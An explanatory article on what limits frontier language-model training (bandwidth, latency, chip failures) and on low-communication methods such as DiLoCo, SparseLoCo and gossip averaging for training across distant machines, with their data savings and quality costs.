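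Multiplying two square matrices (grids of numbers) with sides of length *d* takes *d*³ multiply-and-add operations but moves only about 3*d*² numbers, so larger matrices involve more arithmetic for each number moved. On an H100, the arithmetic and the movement take equal time when *d* is about 900. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and spreading it over more chips cuts the matrices into smaller pieces, with less arithmetic for each number moved. The links between chips are much slower than a chip's own memory, so the pieces must be even larger for the arithmetic to take as long as moving data over those links.

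Splitting the model by layer adds to the problem. If a batch moved through 16 groups of chips in one piece, 15 groups would always be idle, so developers divide the batch into parts that pass through the groups one after another. With *p* groups and *m* parts, the simplest schedule leaves the chips idle for (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time, or 48% for 16 groups and 16 parts. Newer schedules can eliminate the idle time, but they need about twice as many parts as groups, and dividing the batch further makes the matrices smaller.

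Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a run among chips. Their main results rest on these assumptions:

- The run lasts three months.
- The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute according to a 2022 study known as Chinchilla.
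- The batch is about 4 million tokens and the model has about 100 layers. Both grow slowly with the size of the model, at similar rates.
- The chips are H100s in servers of eight, with NVLink inside each server and a slower network, InfiniBand, between servers.
- Chips never fail.

Under these assumptions, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, the threshold is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

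In a simplified calculation, each server needs a block of parameters about 26,000 wide and 26,000 high, and has to process about 600 tokens at a time, for its links and memory to keep up with its chips. A model with 12.5 trillion parameters could keep about 300,000 such servers busy, or 2.4 million H100s. Running at full speed for three months, they would perform roughly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Doubling the model's parameters would quadruple the compute needed, since the model would also need twice the text, but would only double the number of servers it could keep busy.

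A company could still train the larger model by adding more chips and accepting that they would be idle more of the time, but latency sets a harder limit.

### The latency wall

Even with unlimited chips, a step can't take less time than the operations that have to happen in sequence. The model in the simulator has two matrix multiplications per layer, and each step goes through every layer forwards and then backwards, so it includes at least four multiplications per layer, one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each. About half of this is the shortest time they measured for a multiplication on an A100, the chip before the H100, and the rest is for communication between chips.

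With 100 layers, a step therefore takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. A model with *N* parameters trains on 20*N* tokens in 20*N*/*B* steps. If all the steps have to fit into the length of the run, the largest possible model has:

***N* = (length of run × *B*) / (80 × layers × latency)**

With a batch of 4 million tokens, the largest model that can be trained in three months has about 430 trillion parameters. Training a model with *N* parameters on 20*N* tokens takes 6 × *N* × 20*N* FLOP, which is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for a model of this size. No number of chips could finish a larger run in three months, a limit called the latency wall.

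Compute rises with the square of *N*, so doubling the batch size or halving the latency raises the limit on compute by a factor of four. Errors in these inputs are squared too. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimates accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude.

The same paper, together with Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, shows how other assumptions would change the point at which utilisation starts to fall:

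| Assumption | Utilisation falls beyond (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline: H100s, with batch size growing as the sixth root of compute | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Shorter latencies and NVLink speed together | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size growing as roughly the square root of the data | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batch size growing as the cube root of compute | 3 × 10³³ |

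The limit depends most on how the batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph took the cube-root rule from an earlier DeepSeek paper and considered it rather optimistic, partly because many of the models behind it had trained on more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. The square-root rule comes from Zhang and colleagues, who published only days before them. Bergsma and colleagues have since found support for it, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) still cites the amount of data as the main influence on critical batch size. If the square-root rule holds for frontier models, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP is a better estimate than 2 × 10²⁸.

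Better networks also raise the bandwidth limit. NVIDIA offered H100s in a SuperPOD configuration with 4.5 times the bandwidth between servers. In the simplified calculation, latency then becomes the first limit and reduces utilisation only beyond about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

NVIDIA's later GB200 racks use NVLink to connect 72 chips instead of 8. Each chip does arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but by Epoch AI's figures its link to chips outside the NVLink group is still 400 gigabits per second. In the simplified formula, the limit grows with the square of the ratio of chips per NVLink group to the speed of each chip, provided memory keeps pace. Nine times as many chips and 2.5 times the speed would raise the limit about 13-fold, to between 2 and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A full simulation could give a different answer, but the original limit of 2 × 10²⁸ is probably too low for current hardware.

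### Failures become constant

In ordinary synchronous training, every chip waits for all the others at each step, so one broken chip stops the whole run. If chips fail independently, the average time between failures is:

**time between failures of the cluster = time between failures of one chip / number of chips**

If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 150,000 has a failure about every 3.5 minutes.

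Meta recorded a more favourable rate for Llama 3.1 405B. The run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, one every 3.1 hours, or one per chip every 5.8 years. GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the unexpected interruptions, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Staff had to intervene substantially only three times; software handled the rest.

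At that rate, a run on 150,000 chips would be interrupted every 20 minutes. But rates differ widely between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which is about one failure per chip every 11 months. The assumption of one failure per chip per year is therefore realistic for some clusters and too pessimistic for others.

The time lost to a failure depends on how long the run takes to recover. Developers regularly save the state of the model in a checkpoint. After a failure, they replace the broken machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Meta kept productive time above 90% in the Llama run, so each interruption wasted less than 17 minutes on average. If interruptions came every 20 minutes, a 17-minute delay each time would take up most of the run.

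When Meta trained on a cluster of roughly 100,000 GPUs, each failure stopped synchronous training for 10 minutes, and only 44% of the time went into useful training, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). These figures imply a failure about every 18 minutes.

The researchers changed the system so that a failure takes only one copy of the model offline. The other copies keep training and average their gradients without it, and the missing copy catches up once its chips work again. This reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%, without a meaningful loss in accuracy. Decoupled DiLoCo, a method for training across distant data centres, isolates failures in the same way.

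Faster recovery helps on smaller clusters too. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint after every step using less than 0.9% of the time, so a failure loses very little work.

Some faults are harder to notice. A defective chip may return wrong numbers without stopping, and averaging then spreads the error to every copy of the model. Meta traced six of Llama's interruptions to such silent data corruption, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that it happened once every week or two while training Gemini. A chip that slows down can also hold back thousands of others. Meta had to build tools to find these stragglers, because the delay looks like a slow network.

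### How close frontier runs are to each limit

Failures are the most immediate limit. Before the software change, they took up more than half of Meta's time at 100,000 GPUs. At Llama's failure rate, a million H100s would be interrupted every three minutes, while 400,000 newer chips with the same total speed would be interrupted every seven or eight minutes.

Frontier runs can still grow before data movement becomes a serious problem. Grok 4's training run used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 1/40 of the original bandwidth limit (2 × 10²⁸ FLOP) and 1/40,000 of the latency wall (2 × 10³¹ FLOP). If compute kept growing 4.2- to 5-fold a year from there, the largest run would reach the bandwidth limit around the end of 2027 and the latency wall during 2032. Larger batches and newer networks would postpone both dates.

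Batch size is harder to judge because developers rarely publish it. Llama's batch was about a sixth of the estimated critical size. Larger batches could have cut the number of steps by a factor of about 3.5, but the model would have needed about 70% more text to reach the same loss. Reinforcement learning eases this limit because machines can generate many answers independently between updates.

### What changes when the chips are far apart

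Latency rules out some ways of dividing the work over long distances. A distance of 1,000 kilometres adds 5 milliseconds of delay, more than 500 times the 9 microseconds in the latency calculation. If every matrix multiplication had to wait for a signal to cross that distance, the latency wall would fall from 2 × 10³¹ to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the compute used to train Grok 4. With the 100 milliseconds that Epoch AI assumes for a business internet connection, it would fall to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than was used for GPT-3.

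Data parallelism avoids most of this delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two network delays per batch for data parallelism and several per layer for tensor parallelism. Two delays of 100 milliseconds add little to a step that lasts five seconds.

Bandwidth is then the main obstacle. Epoch AI calculates that a business connection of 10 gigabits per second could send a model's gradients in under a second only if the model had at most 560 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 700 times that many.

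Failures also become more frequent when volunteers own the machines, because each machine that leaves counts as a failure. If machines stayed for a day on average, a run with 10,000 of them would lose one about every nine seconds. The whole run could not stop each time, so the remaining machines have to be able to continue without the missing one.

The critical batch size doesn't depend on the distance between chips, but it limits how much a project can compensate for slow links by making updates larger and less frequent. With batches of 100 million tokens, Llama's run would still need about 275,000 updates. At more than three minutes per exchange over home connections, the exchanges alone would take almost two years. A run of this size over the internet would therefore have to synchronise much less often than once per update, or send far less data each time.

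## How can separated machines train one model while exchanging little data?

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long machines with such connections would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) with ordinary data parallelism. For each update, a machine would take about 8 days to send its gradients, at 32 bits each, and receive the average. Training on DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million would require about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

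Even a business connection of 10 gigabits per second would need about 30 years. The amount of data to send depends on three numbers:

**data sent = number of exchanges × values per exchange × bits per value**

Researchers have found ways to reduce each of them, and in principle the savings multiply when one run combines several.

### Exchanging less often: DiLoCo

The best-known way to reduce the number of exchanges comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, trained several copies of a model separately for hundreds of steps at a time and combined them only at the end of each stretch. One round works like this:

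1. Every copy starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Copy *i* trains on its own text for *H* steps, the inner steps, and ends with different parameters, θᵢ. Its optimiser is AdamW, as in ordinary training.
3. The machine running the copy calculates how far the parameters have moved: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This list, the outer gradient, has one number per parameter, just like an ordinary gradient.
4. The machines average their lists: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / *k*, where *k* is the number of copies.
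5. A second update rule, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the shared parameters, and the next round begins.

The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which takes earlier rounds into account:

**new *m* = *β* × old *m* + Δ**

**new θ = old θ − *α* × (Δ + *β* × new *m*)**

The momentum, *m*, is a fading total of past averages. *β* sets how slowly old rounds fade, and *α* sets the size of the update. Douillard and colleagues used 0.9 for *β* and 0.7 for *α*. With these values, if the copies move a parameter by the same amount in every round, *m* builds up to ten times that amount, and the shared parameter moves seven times as far as the copies did. If the copies alternate between moving it up and moving it down, the shared parameter moves only about as far as they did. Momentum therefore speeds up changes that persist from round to round. Without momentum, and with *α* set to 1,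 the rule would replace the shared parameters with the average of the copies. That older method, federated averaging, did clearly worse in Douillard and colleagues' tests.

Machines exchange data only in step 4. Each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism, but a run of *N* steps needs only *N*/*H* of them, so the traffic falls by a factor of *H*. In the main experiment, with *H* = 500, eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model trained for 64,000 steps and synchronised 128 times. The resulting model performed slightly better than one trained with ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text. At the same *H*, the DeepSeek-V3 example would need 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and the 5,000 years would shrink to a little over ten.

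The drawback of this saving is that DiLoCo does not carry out the same calculation as ordinary training. In ordinary data parallelism, all the copies compute their gradients at the same parameters, so the average is exactly the gradient of one large batch. In DiLoCo, the copies' parameters diverge after the first inner step, so each later gradient is computed on a slightly different model, and averaging the final parameters does not give the same result as joint training. The copies drift further apart as *H* increases.

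The largest workable *H* seems to depend on the model. On the 150-million-parameter model, raising *H* from 50 to 1,000 cut traffic to a twentieth and increased perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by only 2.9%. Larger models may tolerate high values less well. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens rose from 18.7 with *H* = 100 to 22.7 with *H* = 500. Recent projects have mostly used values of *H* between 15 and 100.

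DiLoCo also copes well with unreliable machines, as a volunteer project must because its peers come and go. When Douillard and colleagues made each copy of the model miss half of its exchanges at random and continue from its own parameters, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. They also changed the number of copies partway through a run, for example from four to eight or from eight to four. The quality of the result depended on the total compute and hardly at all on when it was available.

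### Sending while training continues: Streaming DiLoCo

Under DiLoCo, the link is idle for most of each round, and then the chips are idle while the whole model crosses the link at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changes the method so that the link and the chips can both be busy most of the time.

The first change was to divide the model into fragments of three layers, each synchronised on its own schedule. For example, with two fragments and 100 steps between synchronisations (*H* = 100), the copies would synchronise one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Every parameter still crosses the link once per 100 steps, so the total traffic stays the same, but the peak is lower. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, which reduces the peak eightfold.

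Douillard and colleagues also let the copies keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the new shared values arrive a few steps later, each copy has already updated its own values, so it takes the midpoint between the two. The shared values are slightly out of date by then, but delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps. Even a one-step delay removes most of the effect of latency, because it gives the signal a full forward and backward pass in which to travel, which takes several seconds for a large model.

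Finally, they sent each value in 4 bits. They tested the complete method with two copies of a one-billion-parameter model and 250 billion tokens. It reached the same loss as ordinary data parallelism while exchanging 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. They estimate that over a link of one gigabit per second, the ordinary run would have taken 1,097 hours and theirs 8.75 hours, which is two hours longer than theirs would take with unlimited bandwidth.

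In the Streaming DiLoCo paper's simulations of a model with 100 billion parameters, ordinary data parallelism needed about 300 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5. A company with its own fibre can easily supply the lower rate, but it is still many times the speed of a home connection.

The simulations also suggest that larger models can need less bandwidth, because each step takes longer and leaves more time for the exchange. This is only true if the number of chips grows slowly. Epoch AI calculated the effect of faster growth using INTELLECT-1, whose copies trained for 38 minutes and then synchronised for about 7. If training and synchronisation overlapped, the exchange could take more than five times as long before the chips had to wait. That would allow a model five times as large if the time between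 exchanges stayed the same, but a developer would normally train a larger model on a larger cluster. For a model *n* times as large, Epoch AI assumes a cluster *n*² times as fast and a batch *n*^0.3 times as big. The time between exchanges then changes by a factor of *n* × *n*^0.3 / *n*², so it falls to 38/*n*^0.7 minutes, while the exchange grows to 7*n* minutes. The two are equal when *n* is about 2.7, and the chips would have to wait if the model were any larger.

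### Sending fewer bits and fewer values

Quantisation reduces the number of bits per value. The 4-bit format in Streaming DiLoCo has one bit for the sign and three for the exponent, so every value becomes a positive or negative power of two. The machines still use 32-bit arithmetic to add up the values they receive, which keeps the sum stable.

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) reduced each value to 2 bits in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. They divided the range of the values into four equal bins and sent only each value's bin, with a short table of the average value in each bin. In their tests, 2 bits gave the same loss as 32 (2.70), but with 1 bit the loss rose to 4.79.

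Sparsification reduces the number of values instead. A machine sends only some of the entries in its list, usually the largest (top-*k*), and the others count as zero. When Douillard and colleagues tried this on outer gradients, every version did worse than lowering the precision, and dropping values at random did worst. But Sarfi and colleagues found that top-*k* could improve the result. The two studies differ mainly in what happens to the values that a machine doesn't send.

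If a machine throws away the values it doesn't send, a parameter that needs many small changes in the same direction may never get any of them. Error feedback solves this by keeping the unsent values and adding them to the next round's changes. Suppose a parameter moves by 0.2 in every round, only values above about 0.9 are large enough to send, and the stored remainder fades by 5% per round. The stored total goes from 0.20 to 0.39, 0.57, 0.74 and 0.91, so the machine sends it in the fifth round.

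### Compressing every step: DeMo

DeMo (decoupled momentum), a method from Nous Research, relies on compression alone. Its machines communicate after every training step, as in ordinary data parallelism, but each message contains only a small part of the update.

Each machine keeps its own momentum, a running total of its gradients, and cuts it into blocks. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites each block as a sum of waves of different frequencies, as image compression does with pixels. The machine sends the largest components and keeps the rest in its momentum for later steps, so the momentum also stores the error feedback. After combining their messages, the machines update the parameters using only the sign of each entry.

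The transform itself may not matter much. When Sarfi and colleagues removed it from DeMo but still had the machines choose the largest values block by block, the loss rose only from 2.83 to 2.87. It rose to 3.48 when the machines chose the largest values from a whole matrix instead. Choosing by block probably prevents a few outliers from taking up the entire message.

DeMo's copies of the model have little chance to drift apart, because they apply the same update after every step. But a step of a large run lasts only seconds, and the chips have to wait if a message takes longer than that. DeMo also can't use AdamW in the usual way, because that optimiser needs the full gradient. According to Sarfi and colleagues, the sign rule is a rough substitute.

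### Combining both: SparseLoCo

Sarfi and colleagues at Covenant AI developed SparseLoCo, which compresses DiLoCo's outer gradients. Simply adding top-*k* to DiLoCo works badly, with or without error feedback. They suspect that the outer momentum keeps repeating the few large changes that top-*k* keeps, until these dominate later updates.

SparseLoCo therefore has no outer momentum. Each machine has a store, *eᵢ*, which begins at zero, and a round ends like this:

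1. The machine adds its latest outer gradient to what remains in the store: *eᵢ* = *β* × old *eᵢ* + Δᵢ, with *β* = 0.95.
2. It picks the largest values in the store, rounds them to 2 bits and sends them.
3. It subtracts what it has sent from the store.
4. All machines average the messages and subtract *α* times the average from the shared parameters.

The first line has the same form as DiLoCo's momentum rule, and Sarfi and colleagues argue that the store does the same job. They first show that giving each machine its own momentum is equivalent to sharing one, because the average of the separate momenta follows the same rule as the shared one, *β* × (old average) + (average of the Δᵢ). They then tested whether momentum still works if every machine keeps removing its largest values, as SparseLoCo does. On a model with 512 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.760, compared with 2.761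 when each machine removed the largest 25% of the values after each round and 2.868 with no outer momentum.

This also explains why sending more data can make the result worse. If the machines send nearly everything, the store stays almost empty and the benefit of momentum disappears. Sending almost nothing also hurts, because too little information gets through. With eight copies and *H* = 15, the best share was about 3% of the values.

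The amounts of data in these tests show how much the two kinds of saving add to each other. Multiplying the message sizes by the number of exchanges gives the total that each machine sent:

| Method (512 million parameters) | Exchanges | Size of each message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism, 16-bit | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,490 GB |
| DiLoCo, *H* = 15, 8-bit | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB |
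| DeMo, 0.78% of values, 8-bit | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, *H* = 15, 3.12% of values, 2-bit | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB |

SparseLoCo also had the lowest loss of the three low-communication methods, though its own developers ran the comparison. Combining it with Streaming DiLoCo on a one-billion-parameter model split into three fragments cut peak traffic to a third with no change in the loss.

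### How SparseLoCo makes a message 146 times smaller

A machine that sends only some of its values must also send their positions. Each position in a list of 671 billion parameters takes 40 bits, 20 times as many as a 2-bit value. SparseLoCo therefore divides each matrix into blocks of 64 × 64, or 4,096 values, and selects the largest values within each block. A position within a block takes only 12 bits, because 2¹² is 4,096.

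If the machine sends 64 values per block (1.56%), the sum is:

- **uncompressed:** 4,096 values × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- **compressed:** 64 values × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

The message is 146 times smaller than the original. Positions make up six-sevenths of it, so they offer the most room for further savings. The theoretical minimum number of bits for *k* positions in a block of 4,096 is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose them. Sarfi and colleagues wrote a coding scheme that comes close to this minimum, using 8.9 bits per position when a block has 32 chosen values and 6.6 when it has 128. With 64 values, it should use between those two figures, which would make the message roughly 190 to 240 times smaller than the original.

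### The 5,000-year example again

With *H* = 30, the machines exchange data 30 times less often, and each message is 146 times smaller. Together, these changes reduce the traffic about 4,400-fold, which cuts the 5,000 years to a little over one year.

The table compares the methods, assuming each machine uploads at 60 megabits per second. It includes only uploads, so the first row is half of Epoch AI's figure.

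| Method (671 billion parameters) | Exchanges | Upload per exchange | Total upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 235,000 | 2.7 TB, 4 days | 2,700 years |
| DiLoCo, *H* = 30 | 7,800 | 2.7 TB, 4 days | 89 years |
| DeMo, 0.78% of values | 235,000 | 13 GB, 29 minutes | 13 years |
| DiLoCo, *H* = 500 | 470 | 2.7 TB, 4 days | 5 years |
| SparseLoCo, *H* = 30, 1.56% of values | 7,800 | 18 GB, 41 minutes | 7 months |

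Exchanging data rarely and keeping the messages small together cut the upload time to the length of a long frontier run, though either method alone would not be enough. With streaming, much of the uploading could happen while the machines compute.

The most important omission from this calculation is that each machine has to download more as the number of machines grows. An ordinary all-reduce avoids this because the sum of two full lists is the same length as each list. With sparse messages, each machine chooses different positions, so the sum has more entries than either message. In SparseLoCo's largest deployment, which trained the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B, each peer uploaded its message to cloud storage and downloaded all the others' messages instead of using an all-reduce.

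With 20 peers, each would have to download 19 messages of 18 gigabytes per exchange in the DeepSeek-V3 example. At 60 megabits per second, this would take 13 hours per exchange and more than 11 years over the whole run. Download speeds are often much higher than upload speeds, but even at 500 megabits per second the total would be 17 months. With 147 peers, each would download as much as one complete uncompressed update, so compression would save data only on uploads. A central server could instead add up the messages and send everyone the result. For 20 peers, that result would have at most 1,280 values per block, as many as 20 separate messages, and fewer wherever peers had chosen the same positions. Sarfi and colleagues mention special all-reduce methods for sparse data as another possibility.

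The two savings partly offset each other. After more inner steps, the copies have more information to exchange, and the best share of values to send rises. In the tests with eight copies of the 512-million-parameter model, it was about 3% with *H* = 15 and 25% with *H* = 100. With 12-bit positions, these settings reduce traffic about 1,100-fold and 900-fold respectively, so exchanging less often did not reduce traffic further once the machines sent the best share of values. With *H* = 15, sending 1.56% of values gave a lower loss than DiLoCo, but with *H* = 50 it gave a higher one. The example's *H* of 30 is between these two settings, and a model a thousand times larger may behave differently.

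The calculation also assumes that the run needs no more updates than the original, but all these methods can lower the model's quality or require more text to reach the same quality. It also leaves out the hardware each peer would need. In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every peer needs a complete copy of the model. With 32-bit numbers, the parameters and the two values per parameter that AdamW stores would take up 8 terabytes, the memory of 100 H100s. A peer with that many H100s would not have to use a home connection, so the example tests the compression but is not a plan for a real run.

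DeepSeek-V3 also needs a lot of bandwidth relative to its computation. Because it is a mixture-of-experts model, training it takes little arithmetic for its size, but copies of the model still have to synchronise all 671 billion parameters.

### Giving up the single global exchange

In all the methods described so far, every machine receives the same combined update, and the slowest connection determines when the next round can start. In gossip methods, each machine instead averages its parameters with only one or two others, and the partners change from round to round, so information takes several rounds to spread through the group. The copies are never quite identical, but DiLoCo's copies also differ most of the time.

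Random pairing brings copies together quickly. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues cite a formula for how much disagreement remains, measured as the squared distance between the copies and their average. If *M* copies form random pairs and each pair averages its values, the expected remainder is:

**remaining disagreement = (*M* − 2) / (2 × (*M* − 1))**

This is 43% for 8 copies and approaches 50% as the number of copies grows. Ten rounds would reduce the disagreement about a thousandfold if training didn't keep adding more.

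In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) combined gossip with DiLoCo's inner steps and outer momentum in a method called GASLoC. They trained a model with 551 million parameters on 11 billion tokens, with *H* = 30. With eight copies and two partners per round, GASLoC matched DiLoCo's loss of 2.64. With 16 copies, GASLoC's loss was 2.72 and DiLoCo's was 2.67, and with only one partner per round GASLoC's loss was 2.81.

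GASLoC can also give a machine with a slow connection less work. In DiLoCo, a round takes as long as the slowest exchange plus the slowest computation, even if these are on different machines. In GASLoC, each machine can do a different number of inner steps, so that they all finish at about the same time. Cagnasso and colleagues simulated eight machines, seven with connections of one gigabit per second and one with a tenth of that speed. With one partner per round, the slow machine did 15 inner steps while the others did 30, and the group reached a given loss considerably sooner than with DiLoCo. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps a central synchroniser but avoids waiting for slow machines by updating the model as soon as enough copies have sent their results.

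Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, who work at Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, split DiLoCo's exchange into two parts. One part averages the parameters from the end of the last round and runs in the background while the copies do their next inner steps. The other part averages the newest changes, and training has to stop for it. Either part can involve all the copies, only pairs, or be left out. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, with eight copies and *H* = 100, and simulated how much of the time the chips would spend computing on slow links:

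| Background exchange | Exchange that stops training | Perplexity | Time computing at 100 Mbps | Time computing at 200 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All copies (DiLoCo) | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| Pairs | Pairs | 15.83 | 49% | 66% |
| All copies | Pairs | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |
| All copies | None | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |

Ordinary data parallelism reached a perplexity of 14.85, but its chips would have been computing only 1% of the time. Only the version in the second row is pure gossip. The version in the last row still averages all the copies, but they never have to wait if the connection is fast enough. At 200 megabits per second, this version would process a trillion tokens in about 16 weeks, compared with 29 for DiLoCo.

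Gossip is also less fragile. If one link fails during an all-reduce, the machines may have to restart the exchange, whereas a failed exchange between two gossip partners only leaves their copies of the model slightly more different for one round.

Gossip also helps in very large groups, because a machine's downloads don't grow with the number of peers. However, both gossip methods sent uncompressed values in the experiments. Two uncompressed 32-bit updates contain as much data as 293 SparseLoCo messages, so in a run with 20 peers, downloading everyone's compressed message takes far less data than exchanging full updates with two partners. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues expect that compression would work with their method too, but have not tested it.

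Gossip also seems to work less well in larger groups, where it would be most useful. When they doubled the number of copies from 8 to 16, with the same total batch and 10 billion tokens, pure gossip's perplexity rose from 19.4 to 22.2, while DiLoCo's rose from 18.7 to 20.0. Cagnasso and colleagues saw the same pattern on a model with 134 million parameters. With two partners per round, GASLoC's loss was 0.02 above DiLoCo's with 8 copies and 0.09 above it with 32.

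## How much model quality do these methods cost?

Like gossip, DiLoCo loses quality as the number of copies grows, so a run over the internet could match a frontier run in compute and still produce a worse model.

One cause of the quality loss is drift. The copies move apart during the *H* steps they train alone, so the average of their changes is a worse update than one all the machines compute together.

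It also matters whether the copies average before or after applying the optimiser. Suppose an optimiser uses only the sign of each gradient, and two copies have gradients of +3 and −1 for the same parameter. Ordinary data parallelism averages first, gets +1 and takes a full step. If each copy applies the optimiser before averaging, the two steps cancel and the parameter doesn't move. AdamW is less crude, but it divides each gradient by the typical size of recent ones, so the order still changes the result.

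Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, separated the two causes by averaging 64 copies of a 178-million-parameter model after every step, which leaves no time for drift. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.880, averaging after every step reached 3.157, and DiLoCo with *H* = 30 reached 3.208. Over 80% of DiLoCo's extra loss therefore appeared without drift, although the two 64-copy runs also used different outer optimisers.

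Small batches add to the problem. Researchers usually keep the total batch the same when they add copies, so each copy gets less text per step and its gradient is noisier. In the test with 64 copies, each copy got about 8,000 tokens per step, or four passages of text. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) finds in a simplified mathematical model that several copies produce more noise than one copy with the same total batch. In that model, adding copies always helps if each copy's batch stays the same size, so that the total batch grows.

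### The DiLoCo scaling laws

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) at Google made the most systematic measurements in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo, using *H* = 30 for DiLoCo. Each model trained on a total of 20 tokens per parameter, regardless of how many copies shared the text. For models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched for the best batch size and learning rates for each combination of model size and training method. For the two largest models, they predicted these settings from the smaller ones and tested at most four copies.

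The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of ordinary training:

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
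| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

DiLoCo with a single copy of the model saves no communication, but it beat ordinary training at every model size because the outer momentum improves learning. With two copies, it also did better from 2.4 billion parameters upwards. With eight copies, it was always worse, but the gap shrank as the models grew.

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better with model size than ordinary training. Their fitted curves imply that DiLoCo should overtake ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters with four copies of the model, and at roughly 10 billion with eight. In the actual four-copy runs, however, DiLoCo was still 0.3% worse at both 4 and 10 billion parameters, although its disadvantage had shrunk steadily up to 2.4 billion. Imperfect settings could explain the remaining gap, since nobody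 tuned the two largest models directly.

Doubling or quadrupling the batch size hurt ordinary training considerably but changed DiLoCo's loss much less. At large enough batch sizes, even DiLoCo with eight copies did better than ordinary training. Larger batches mean fewer sequential updates, so DiLoCo could ease the limit set by the critical batch size. The comparison between the methods also hardly changed when models with up to four copies trained on 4 or 16 times as much text, as developers often do.

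### From loss to compute

Small differences in loss are expensive to make up. In the study's fit for ordinary training, loss is proportional to *N*^(−0.0953), where *N* is the number of parameters. The amount of text grows in proportion to *N*, so compute grows with *N*², and:

**compute penalty = (DiLoCo's loss / ordinary loss)^(2 / 0.0953), or roughly the ratio of losses to the power of 21**

A run with 1% higher loss would need about 23% more compute to catch up. With eight copies, the penalty is a factor of 2.2 at 35 million parameters, 1.6 at 180 million and 1.25 at 2.4 billion.

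Epoch AI estimates from the same study that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to dividing compute by 1.5. This is about right for models of a few hundred million parameters and somewhat pessimistic for the largest model trained with eight copies. Epoch AI then assumes that every further eightfold increase in copies divides effective compute by another 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.43, using 10,000 copies would divide effective compute by 1.5^4.43, or about 6.

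Epoch AI itself calls this extrapolation naive. It goes to 1,250 times the largest number of copies in the data, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. The calculation gives 2.7 if it starts from the 1.25 measured at 2.4 billion parameters, and almost 9 if it starts from the 1.6 implied by a formula that Charles and colleagues fitted jointly to all their model sizes and numbers of copies.

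### Does each eightfold increase cost the same?

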